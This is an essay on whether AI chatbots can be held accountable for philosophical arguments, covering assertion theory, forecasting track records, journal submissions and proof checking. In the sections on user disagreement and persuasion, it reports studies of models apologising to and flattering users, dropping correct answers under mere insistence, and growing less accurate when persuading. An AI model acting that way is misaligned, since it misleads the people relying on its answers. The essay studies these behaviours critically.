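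Löhr is more convincing about the gap than about how to close it. If we called chatbots responsible, the student could complain to the chatbot and receive an apology, but she can already do that. We could also deny that chatbots fully assert things and still be able to describe what they do, because philosophers have proposed several alternative descriptions.

### Partial speakers

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe in which the user pretends there is a speaker. Williams and Bayne object that this puts an advanced chatbot on a level with a calculator. They call chatbots "proto-asserters" and compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. The toddler has some of what it takes to assert, since she partly understands the word and learns when adults correct her, but nobody treats her as a fully accountable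 speaker.

Williams and Bayne base their case partly on behaviour. Chatbots defend their claims, explain them and retract them under pressure, though not perfectly. They also seem to switch between stating and pretending, which is why a falsehood is a fault in an answer but not in a short story. Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two of Meta's Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. The recalibrating thermometer has none of these features. Williams and Bayne think that if an engineer added them, it would become harder to insist that the thermometer was not even a proto-asserter.

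Some philosophers conclude that a computer can make assertions because passengers can learn that a flight is late from its loudspeaker announcement, just as they can from an employee's. Almotahari (2025) disagrees in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, arguing that asserting in the central sense involves giving one's word as part of a cooperative conversation, which requires respect for what the other person is trying to find out. This respect calls for respect in return. Almotahari holds that we owe present models none, and infers that they are not cooperative speakers. The inference depends on a moral premise, so anyone unsure what people owe to AI systems should be equally unsure of the conclusion.

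Leighton accepts that chatbots take part in language, but distinguishes being sensitive to norms from being responsible under them. A model adjusts when a user corrects it, without recognising the claim as its own commitment. Williams and Bayne think such capacities come in degrees, whereas Leighton sees a difference in kind. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, attributes the difference to social position. To be committed is to be in a position where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop relying on your word, and no test of ability can show that a system is in that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put an AI system there.

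Despite their different labels, these views all allow that a chatbot can respond to an objection, sometimes well, which is much of what Marsili's duty to answer challenges requires of a speaker. A critic can therefore argue with a chatbot but cannot penalize it for a bad answer.

### Who would own the record?

It is possible to have a track record without having anything to lose. Hume still has one, though he is dead. But whoever or whatever has the record must stay the same long enough for its past to be evidence about its future.

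An instance is a poor candidate for building a track record because its record ends with the conversation. A version is a better one because every conversation with it samples the same system, and researchers can ask it more questions in a day than colleagues could ask Lewis in his lifetime.

But versions don't last. One may have a successor before a journal has found referees for a paper about it. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores on reasoning puzzles, has entries for three versions of Gemini 4 within a month: Argon on 13 October 2026, Carbon on 10 November (though selected users already had it in October) and Hydrogen on 12 November. By contrast, Lewis published the book that answered his critics more than a decade after he first defended modal realism.

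How well one version's record predicts the next version's behavior depends on what the record measures. On the oldest of ARC Prize's three puzzle sets, the Gemini versions Argon and Carbon both scored 98.5%, so Argon's record there was an excellent guide to Carbon's performance. But on questions neither could answer, Argon guessed 4% of the time and Carbon 11%, so someone relying on Argon's record would have met nearly three times as many bluffs as expected. Nobody knows whether the quality of a version's philosophical arguments carries over to the next, as puzzle-solving did, or changes, as guessing did.

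A product name such as "Claude" lasts longer, but a record under that name combines the work of systems that may disagree. If one version defends compatibilism and the next denies it, no one has changed their mind, and there may be nobody to ask why the position changed. The company behind the name can lose customers, but they judge it mostly on other things. A bad argument about free will hardly matters to them unless the company has promised to take responsibility for such arguments.

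In forecasting contests, track records belong to named bots, such as "laertes" and "cassi". The best bots are usually specialised systems built by start-ups, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Amateurs also do well, and hobbyists were seven of the top ten bot makers in one 2026 tournament (*FutureEval Spring Results*). A maker can put a new model inside a bot and keep the name. Such a bot is rather like a pseudonymous blogger, because its name carries a record that the person or firm behind it would not want spoiled.

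Other bots have their version in their name, which makes a break in the record easier to see. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a bot named after Gemini 2.5 Pro and a search tool came 37th of 551 in one contest in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn. For spring 2026, the post reports that a bot named after Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130. We can't tell from these results whether either system was getting better or worse by spring 2026.

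### Forecasting, where claims resolve

Forecasters can build track records because their questions resolve. By a set date, the event has either happened or not, and a rule fixed in advance scores each forecast. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

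*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an average Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a leading benchmark, while superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, averaged 0.081 (lower is better). AI had probably caught up by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

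AI systems have also beaten people in open competition. The website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots can enter. De Neufville (2026) shows in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026 the bot laertes led the summer contest with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621, and that bots held five of the top ten places. (De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots.) AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems finished the contest in the top two places. No AI had won the Cup before.

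A separate Metaculus contest compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

| Season | Bots' score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
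| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still each beat every bot. The result also depends on which bots are counted, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The best bots change from season to season, so the table is a track record for the field, not for any single system.

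Philosophy has nothing like this, because no event on a set date will settle whether compatibilism is true. Someone who is 80% confident in it would score 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false, and we can't tell which score applies. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says we must score forecasters only against one another, but doing this with philosophers wouldn't help, since we would still need the outcome to see who was closer. We could score a model's predictions of the next PhilPapers Survey results, but even very accurate predictions would only show that the model knew what philosophers think, and dissenters claim that most philosophers are wrong.

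### What could stand in for a score

Without outcomes to check, critics have to look at how an arguer deals with criticism. One possible measure is how many objections an argument has survived. Lewis's replies are some evidence for his arguments because able people pressed the objections and other able people judged the answers. A chatbot can produce a reply to any objection, so a reply alone is weak evidence that the argument survived.

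Selecting which arguments to publish makes this worse. Suppose a bad argument has a 10% chance of getting through a round of objections by luck. A user who generates 50 bad arguments can expect five to get through, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. If the user publishes only one that got through, readers won't see the failures. A philosopher could do the same, but writing 50 papers would take most of a career. The number of objections an AI argument has survived is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many other arguments failed.

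Another measure is whether a system gives the same answer when the wording of a question changes. This is easier to study in AI systems than in people, because a researcher can put a question to one version in a hundred fresh conversations, with no memory carried between them. Suppose the version affirms compatibilism in 70 of them and denies it in 30. Whichever view is right, at most 70 of its answers are true. Inconsistency therefore limits how reliable a version can be, but a version that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong every time.

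Withdrawals are harder to interpret in a chatbot than in a philosopher. Lewis gave up his argument from ordinary language after years of defending it, which suggests that the criticism had some force. A chatbot may withdraw a claim whenever almost anyone objects because, as Leighton explains, training can reward replies that begin with an apology. Its withdrawal is evidence that an objection is sound only if it withdraws more often in response to sound objections than unsound ones. If a version withdraws after 90% of sound objections and 80% of unsound ones, a withdrawal raises the odds that the objection is sound by a factor of only 9/8. If the rates are 90% and 10%, the factor is nine. Researchers could measure these rates using objections whose quality is not in dispute, such as those that point out a plain logical error, but this would be harder with objections that philosophers disagree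 about.

### Does a record in another field count?

People carry trust from one field to another. Lewis's influential work on other topics probably helped get philosophers to consider modal realism. An AI system with a strong record in forecasting or mathematics might seem to deserve the same trust when it argues against a philosophical consensus.

Alexander writes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. One such kind is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic victory at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, the forecast can't be scored directly. Philosophical questions are even less like traditional ones, and because they never resolve, nobody can measure how much of that success carries over to them.

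Mathematics may be a better guide to part of philosophical work. AI systems now solve important open problems in mathematics, which de Neufville cites as a reason he changed his mind about their forecasting. A mathematician can check a proof step by step without trusting its source, so a record of correct proofs is good evidence that a system can find long chains of valid reasoning. That ability matters when a philosophical dispute depends on logic, as it did when Forrest and Armstrong argued that Lewis's principle led to contradiction. It matters less for Pereboom's four cases, where the reasoning is short and the dispute is over a premise. A system's record in mathematics therefore gives readers some reason to believe its report that a conclusion follows, but much less reason to believe its report that Plum is innocent.

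## Can critics answer an AI that argues in many conversations at once?

Critics can test a premise such as Plum's innocence only if they know that someone has asserted it. When a chatbot gives a student Pereboom's four cases in private, only the student can object, and the student may not know the standard replies. A mistake that a referee would catch in a journal article can therefore survive in thousands of private conversations.

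A correction in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. Some chatbots keep notes on a user between conversations, but those notes don't help other users. Publishing the objection helps more, since a later version of the chatbot may learn it in training and a chatbot that searches the web may find it. Even then, nothing obliges the chatbot to mention it, whereas readers could expect Pereboom to address McKenna's published objection whenever he used the cases again.

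Professional philosophers may be moving their own work into private conversations too. In August 2026, Leiter Reports published a complaint that philosophers in some of the most prestigious departments, who have perhaps two dozen colleagues to consult, now prefer to work alone with a chatbot. This is one critic's impression, but if it is right, colleagues are losing the chance to object before an argument is published.

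Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, describes the influence in these conversations as non-reciprocal. Monti starts from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that when people talk to understand one another, they claim that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere, and their listeners may contest each claim. Monti argues that chatbots don't make or contest such claims as people do, yet they affect what their users think and want. The student may leave with a new view of free will, but the conversation doesn't change the model's weights.

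### How models respond when users disagree

Since the user is usually the only critic present, much depends on what a chatbot does when she objects. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested this with 14 models. They prepared 210 questions in health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third of the questions asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Each model answered, and the researchers then challenged the answer in one of six ways:

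- factual correction ("That's completely false")
- evidence ("That's baseless")
- competence ("Your reasoning is flawed")
- established knowledge ("That contradicts standard interpretations")
- role ("You're not qualified to advise on this")
- accountability ("That advice could cause real harm")

Each challenge had mild, medium and strong wordings, and the researchers used each kind of challenge only with questions it suited. This produced 32,340 replies. Another AI model then coded every reply on four layers, and the researchers checked a sample of its codes against a person's.

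| Layer | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Did the model keep its answer? | Kept 65.0%, softened 18.4%, dropped 15.1%, replaced 1.5% |
| Authority | Did it still rely on its own knowledge? | Yes in 75.0%; otherwise it deferred to the user or an outside expert |
| Social strategy | How did it treat the user? | Agreed, praised or apologised in 85.1%; pushed back in 2.3% |
| Support | What did it offer in defence? | Reasoning in 55.9%, a named source in 12.0%; otherwise a bare assertion or a vague appeal to authority |

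Models appeared to concede much more often than they changed their claims. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 58.7% of those kept the original claim. In one exchange, the user doubts that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model replies that the user is right, repeats that the Wall fell in 1989, and apologises for the error. Models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. A student who gets an apology therefore can't assume that her objection changed the model's answer.

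The models also differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 dropped its answer in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. More capable models were not consistently firmer, so the differences probably come from how each developer trained its models.

None of the questions came from philosophy, but a defender of a philosophical consensus might well make the "established knowledge" challenge to a dissenter. Telling a model that experts disagree with it had only slightly more effect than the average challenge. Models kept their explanations 2.4 percentage points less often and their advice 3.3 points less often.

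The figures for softened claims are the least reliable. Two people who coded the same replies agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 69% of cases, largely because it is hard to tell when a restatement becomes a revision. They agreed more often on whether the model had given up its claim.

### Good objections and insistence

None of the scripted challenges gave a new reason to doubt the answer. The models' first answers to the factual questions were also correct about 96% of the time, so a model that abandoned one was nearly always yielding to insistence.

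A good objection identifies a premise or a step, and it deserves the same response no matter who raises it or how politely. Critics led Pereboom to rewrite his first case by identifying what had to change, which they could not have done by just saying "that's baseless."

Alnasser and colleagues found that models dropped or replaced their claims in 16.6% of replies to insistence, which limits how much anyone can learn from a model's withdrawal. They did not measure how often models yield to good objections. Even if models always did, a withdrawal would multiply the odds that an objection was sound by at most 1/0.166, or about six. For the DeepSeek model, the factor would be at most 2.5.

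For GPT-5.2, it could be as high as 125, but only if the model yields to sound objections. These limits are rough, partly because the coding counts some sensible replies as dropped claims. For example, if a model first recommends a painkiller for frequent migraines and then, when challenged, tells the user to see a doctor, it has arguably improved its answer.

Other research summarised by Alnasser and colleagues suggests that models often give in when users insist. Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2024 that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user only asked whether they were sure, and that this lowered their accuracy by 17% on average. Two studies from 2025 found that models change their positions and become less accurate when the pressure continues over several turns. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that models are too confident in their first answers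 but overreact to contradiction, so the same model can look stubborn in one exchange and compliant in the next. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to training, in which the people who rate answers sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one.

A compatibilist and an incompatibilist could each press a compliant chatbot until it agreed, and each could leave thinking they had won the argument, though neither concession would be evidence about free will.

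### The hours it takes to answer

Producing an argument now also takes much less work than answering one. Saunders (2026) notes in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* that a long argument used to take months, and that whoever spent those months on it usually knew where it was weak. Saunders adds that AI has made checking easier too, but mostly where a machine can test a claim against something definite. Philosophical claims can rarely be tested that way. Many philosophical debates also have room for one more counterexample, which *Time for Slow Philosophy* regards as the sort of contribution language models make easily.

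*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people's conversations with AI models lasted nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, when told to use facts and evidence, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. If a critic needs 15 minutes to check a claim, checking 25 claims from one nine-minute conversation takes 6¼ hours. A chatbot can hold 1,000 such conversations at the same time, and checking them all would take 6,250 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

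The total is much smaller if the conversations repeat one another. If all 1,000 contained the same 25 claims, the critic could check them once, in 6¼ hours, and publish the result. But she would then have to get her reply to 1,000 people she can't identify.

Critics can also use a chatbot to draft a reply in minutes, which reduces the imbalance, but they still have to check the draft before signing it. Some philosophers would rather not engage at all. According to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel of the University of California, Riverside, doesn't want to receive AI-written emails about philosophy.

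### Arguments that reach the journals

Specialists do see some AI-written text, because people submit it to journals. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimated how much of it is published. He drew on two respected open-access journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and two large archives of philosophy papers. His sample of published work contained 11,954 papers from 2021 onwards.

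Noichl used MELD, an open-source detector that scores how much a text resembles AI writing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Noichl treated the papers from 2021 and 2022 as human writing and set the score threshold so that MELD wrongly flagged 1% of them. The flagged share rises after 2022 and reaches about 12% in 2026. If the false alarm rate has stayed at 1%, false alarms explain only about one of those 12 percentage points.

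The estimate covers any text that an AI model generated or processed, so it includes human arguments that an AI translated or polished. It also doesn't measure how many of the papers express dissent. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) reports Noichl's warning that another detector or threshold would give a different figure.

Whether one counts articles or words matters as much. Leiter Reports describes how Julian Nyarko checked law review articles with a commercial detector called Pangram. It found some AI text in 25 of 165 articles from 2026, or 15.2%, up from 3.3% the year before. But only 5.5% of the 2026 articles seemed to contain more than 5% AI-written words, and AI had written about 1.1% of all the words.

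Editors see far more AI text than readers do, since they reject most of it. Udo Schuklenk, a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), he reports that some authors now submit two or three article-length manuscripts a week on widely different topics. If an author submits three, and two referees each spend five hours on every manuscript, the refereeing takes 30 hours a week.

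Journals outside philosophy have better figures. *Organization Science*, a management journal, received 42% more submissions in the two years after ChatGPT's first year than in the two years before. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) attribute nearly all of the increase to heavily AI-generated papers. They analysed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews, and found more AI writing in the reviews as well. According to the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III*, over 30% of reviews show some AI involvement, so some of the criticism an author receives may come from a chatbot.

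ScholarOne, a system that many journals use to handle manuscripts, recorded 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In *Is Growth Always Good News?*, Dahl (2026) found that submissions grew fastest, by 81%, at the smallest journals, which often rely on part-time editors. Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, says the data can't show how much of the increase was caused by AI, since growing research fields and new researchers could produce a similar pattern.

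Most editors protect their referees with desk rejection, turning papers down without sending them for review. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections on ScholarOne rose by 72%, while all decisions rose by 43%. If Schuklenk's author gets three desk rejections a week, at half an hour each, the work falls from 30 hours to an hour and a half. But nobody has answered the arguments, and the author can send the papers to another journal.

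Replying in full takes a lot of work even when the faults are plain. When the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a paper with fake AI-generated references, it took an article in *Bioethics* to expose it, and the journal then retracted the paper (Leiter Reports, *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references*, 2026). A bad premise about free will is much harder to demonstrate than an invented reference.

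AI also makes it harder to interpret an author's reply to referees. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) reports that editors now receive complete revisions within an evening. A revision used to take weeks of work, so it was some evidence that the author had thought about the objections. A revision produced overnight may appear to answer every objection even if the author understood none of them.

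One response is to limit how much each person can submit. The main example in Jones (2026), *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, is the limit recently set by arXiv, the largest preprint server. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, gives that limit as two submissions a month. Such a cap restores some of the old constraint on publishing, since an author with ten arguments has to choose which to submit, but it doesn't affect private conversations.

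### Why repetition is not corroboration

A student who hears that her friends' chatbots also sided with Pereboom has little more reason to accept his view if the chatbots are all instances of one version. The instances share the same weights, so if training has given the version a bias, the bias will affect most of its conversations. If she counted each chatbot as further support, she would be a little like the man Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined, who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. The comparison isn't exact, because instances vary in their wording and sometimes in their conclusions.

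Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent voices. Take n sources whose estimates are equally reliable, each with variance σ². Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two sources, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the sources always err together. The average of all n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

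m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With 1,000 conversations and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000/500.5, or about two.

| Correlation (r) | 10 conversations count as | 1,000 conversations count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As the number of conversations n grows, the effective number of independent voices approaches 1/r, so at a correlation r of 0.5, no number of conversations can count for more than two voices. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for chatbots on philosophical questions. Further conversations show more precisely how a version tends to answer, but this is a fact about the version and not about free will.

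The formula also reduces the weight of human consensus, as an AI's defender could fairly point out. If philosophers' shared training gives their judgments a correlation of just 0.05, the 900 physicalists in the 2020 survey count as about 20 independent voices. That is still ten times as many as two, but both numbers are far smaller than the head counts.

None of this weakens Pereboom's argument, and readers who can assess its premises don't need to know how many sources agree with it. That number matters to people who, like Goldman's layperson, can't assess the premises and rely on the number instead.

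### How far conversations change minds

Repetition can change what people believe even when it adds almost no evidence. If the same argument persuades 1,000 students in separate conversations, a later survey will record 1,000 opinions that came from one argument.

The best evidence on how persuasive chatbots are comes from politics. In a study later published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

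The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by about 12 points. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with the larger GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Those told simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers found this by checking 466,769 claims. Participants saw only their own conversation, so they would have found the drop in accuracy much harder to notice.

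*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 820 people in the United States held short online debates against either a person or GPT-4. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without them. If the human had an even chance of doing so, GPT-4's chance would be about 65%. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

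Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information added less than half a point on average, so it may matter less than the debate experiment suggests. Persuasion also depends on the subject. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary, describes an experiment in which models argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump to more than 2,300 Americans. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by only two or three points out of 100, perhaps because most people had already made up their minds.

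Most students have not made up their minds about compatibilism, so a chatbot might move them further than it moves voters. But a political argument can cite figures about crime or hospital waiting times, and few such facts bear on whether Plum deserves blame. If models persuade by supplying information, they may be less persuasive in philosophy. Salvi and colleagues left out topics that require advanced knowledge, and both experiments recruited members of the public through online platforms. We can therefore infer little from the results about whether a chatbot could change the mind of someone who has taught the free will debate for years.

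The models in both experiments were also told to argue for one side, as in dissent on request. A student who asks a neutral question may get a more balanced answer and be less affected by it. But if a model became more persuasive about free will by arguing worse, this would be harder to detect than in politics, where researchers can check many of the claims.

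## Does accountability matter if the argument is good?

Suppose a chatbot presents Pereboom's four-case argument to a student, who finds no fault in it but then remembers that nobody is accountable for the text. Many philosophers would say she still has just as much reason to accept the conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Neither property depends on who wrote the argument. Rejecting an argument because of who produced it is a textbook fallacy, and requiring an author with something to lose looks like a version of it.

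Eva and colleagues rely on this idea when they argue that journals should consider excellent papers by AI. They think a philosophy journal exists mainly to spread excellent philosophy. They imagine Bob, who wakes in the night to find that he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal with a letter explaining what happened, and the referees and editors accept it before they read the letter. They expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish the paper, and to say the same if Bob had thrown his laptop downstairs and the fall had typed it. They also think editors should be delighted to receive an excellent paper from a philosopher known for incoherent talks and terrible papers.

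Philosophy might need less trust than journalism does. Viewers have to take a reporter's word for what happened, but readers can largely judge a philosophy paper's reasoning for themselves, because the paper should contain the proof of its claims. When an author describes what McKenna conceded, however, or claims that nobody has answered a certain objection, readers are taking the author's word much as viewers take a reporter's. A student may not notice an error in such a description that a specialist would catch.

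### Authors nobody can question

Journals already publish work by people they cannot hold to account. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* told Eva and colleagues that it considers pseudonymous papers even if its editors don't know who wrote them. Journals also publish work by people who have died. In another of their examples, a philosopher called Smith dies after having an excellent paper accepted. Withdrawing the paper would be absurd, so accountability can't be a requirement for publishing.

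Most of these authors are more accountable than they look, however.

| Author | Who could answer an objection | What the author risked in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, who dies after acceptance | Nobody, though the editors could correct errors | His whole reputation, since he expected to live |
| An anonymous author whom the editors know | The author, through the editors | Standing with the editors, and with everyone if the name gets out |
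| A pseudonymous author unknown even to the editors | The author, under the pseudonym | Exposure, months of work and any record the pseudonym has |
| A chatbot with no person behind the paper | Another instance, which may not hold the same view | Nothing |

Smith wrote his paper expecting to defend it for the rest of his career, and his death did not make it less careful. A manuscript that a dead philosopher never published is a better example for Eva and colleagues, because the philosopher may have held it back over doubts about it.

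In every case the editors and referees still check the paper, and the journal's reputation suffers if they do it badly. That may be enough when such papers are rare. A journal that publishes one paper a year by an untraceable author can take extra care over it, but it could not do the same for forty. So the examples show that philosophy can do without an accountable author for some papers, but not that it could for most. Eva and colleagues are also cautious, and would limit the number of AI papers and have a person vouch for each one.

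In practice, an editor may not need to ask whether AI wrote a paper. Daniel Greco, commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, says he has yet to see a good paper that looked AI-written. The suspicious ones, he says, go on for pages saying very little or have other serious faults, and he recommends rejecting them for those faults. This treats authors fairly, but someone still has to read each paper before rejecting it.

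### Evidence about evidence

In his July 2026 reply to the objection, quoted in Daily Nous, Eric Schwitzgebel grants that a sound argument is sound whether David Chalmers publishes it in a leading journal or an unknown writer posts it on an obscure blog. But readers have limited time, attention and expertise, so they have to decide what to read, how far to trust an author on details, and how far to let an author's phrasing and assumptions shape their thinking. They make these decisions before they have assessed the argument, or when they can't fully assess it, so they need meta-evidence, which is evidence about how good a piece of evidence is.

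A journal's name is meta-evidence because it indicates that several experts have applied demanding standards. Schwitzgebel thinks a human expert's authorship is meta-evidence too. In his view, experts think differently from language models, and better, and even their small word choices reflect knowledge they aren't aware of having.

An expert might let a model write the paper and then check that it matches what she thinks. Schwitzgebel gives two reasons why checking a paper this way is weaker than writing it. When she checks, she can easily accept a word that is only roughly right, because she doesn't have to search for the word herself. And since experts don't know everything that guides their own phrasing, they can't notice everything missing from someone else's. He does not conclude that philosophers should never use language models.

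In a comment on his argument, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran describes talking to someone at OpenAI who had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. If judging a paper takes an hour, a reader would spend about 100 hours finding each one worth reading. If one in five papers by a known expert is worth reading, finding one would take about five hours. The story is second-hand, and models improve quickly, but a reader who skips papers like these commits no fallacy, because she has not read the arguments and so has not rejected them.

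Meta-evidence also affects how hard people try to understand what they read. Another commenter had Claude continue a half-finished paper and found some of the reasoning hard to follow. The commenter would have assumed that a human author's difficult passage made sense and would be worth the effort, but did not have that confidence in Claude. A good argument that is hard to follow may therefore persuade no one if readers suspect that a machine wrote it.

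None of this requires the author to have anything to lose, since a paper by an expert who died last year is as promising as one by a living expert. Schwitzgebel gives readers a reason to want to know who wrote a text, but that isn't a reason to want someone to blame.

### Whether publication makes authorship irrelevant

Dale Miller, in the same discussion at Daily Nous, accepts that human authorship is useful evidence about a paper found at random online. But he thinks publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. A commenter calling himself Grumpy Logician replies that quality varies greatly even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees. Miller would also rather read a philosopher he respects, but he sees no clear reason to prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI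 if the same journal has accepted both.

Whether he is right depends on how good the referees are. Suppose 30% of human submissions and 3% of AI submissions are good, and referees accept half of the good papers.

| | Human papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Good before review | 30% | 3% |
| Good among those accepted, if referees also pass 5% of bad papers | 81% | 24% |
| Good among those accepted, if they pass only 0.5% of bad papers | 98% | 76% |

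Better refereeing narrows the gap but doesn't close it unless bad papers almost never get through. The figures are invented, though, and the result depends heavily on the first row. The gap would vanish if AI submissions were as good as human ones, and if they were better, human authorship would count slightly against a paper.

Schwitzgebel's argument therefore depends on experts still thinking better than models, which one commenter, Matt, thinks is open to challenge. Such claims can go out of date quickly. Kris Rhodes wrote in the same discussion that a computer's purported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, was not yet worth reading but might be in a few years. AI helped prove the hypothesis that November. It will be harder to tell when models have overtaken philosophers, because philosophers have no agreed way to score the results. The point about passive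 approval will last longer, since it applies whenever a person endorses a machine's text as a sign that she has thought it through.

### What a proof checker can replace

Mathematicians can check a result without trusting its author. Matthew Braham, arguing at Daily Nous for an open mind about AI philosophy, points to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when equations built from polynomials can be reversed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find an explicit counterexample, and other mathematicians began checking it. They didn't need to know how reliable Claude was, because anyone can test a counterexample by calculation.

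A long proof takes more work to check, but a program such as Lean can check that each step follows from the earlier ones. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that November, both with versions for Lean. VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, holds that some algebraic quantities are far harder to compute than others. Anyone can run the check, so readers don't have to rely on either company's reputation.

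Philosophers can put arguments into Lean too. Let B1 to B4 mean that Plum is blameworthy in the first, second, third and fourth of Pereboom's cases. The symbol ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". A bare version of the argument is:

```
theorem plum (B1 B2 B3 B4 : Prop)
  (h1 : ¬B1)
  (h2 : ¬B1 → ¬B2)
  (h3 : ¬B2 → ¬B3)
  (h4 : ¬B3 → ¬B4) : ¬B4 :=
  h4 (h3 (h2 h1))
```

Premise h1 is that Plum isn't blameworthy when neuroscientists manipulate him directly. Premises h2 to h4 are that if he is blameless in one case, he is blameless in the next. The last line is the proof, which passes the check. It applies these premises in turn to conclude that he isn't blameworthy in the fourth case.

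But Lean doesn't check whether h1 to h4 are true. A compatibilist who is sure that Plum is blameworthy in the fourth case can keep h2, h3 and h4, reason backwards, and prove that Plum is blameworthy in the first case, and Lean will accept that proof too. Together the two proofs show that h1 to h4 can't all be true if Plum is blameworthy in the fourth case. Both sides already knew this, and they disagree about which claim to give up.

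Lean also can't check whether the letters stand for the right things. If "blameworthy" means deserving punishment in the first case and merely deserving criticism in the fourth, the premises linking the cases may be much less plausible than they look, and only a person who understands the words will notice. Mathematicians have a similar worry. The Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI and mathematics that Patrick Lin quotes in the discussion, says the difficulty lies in translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one.

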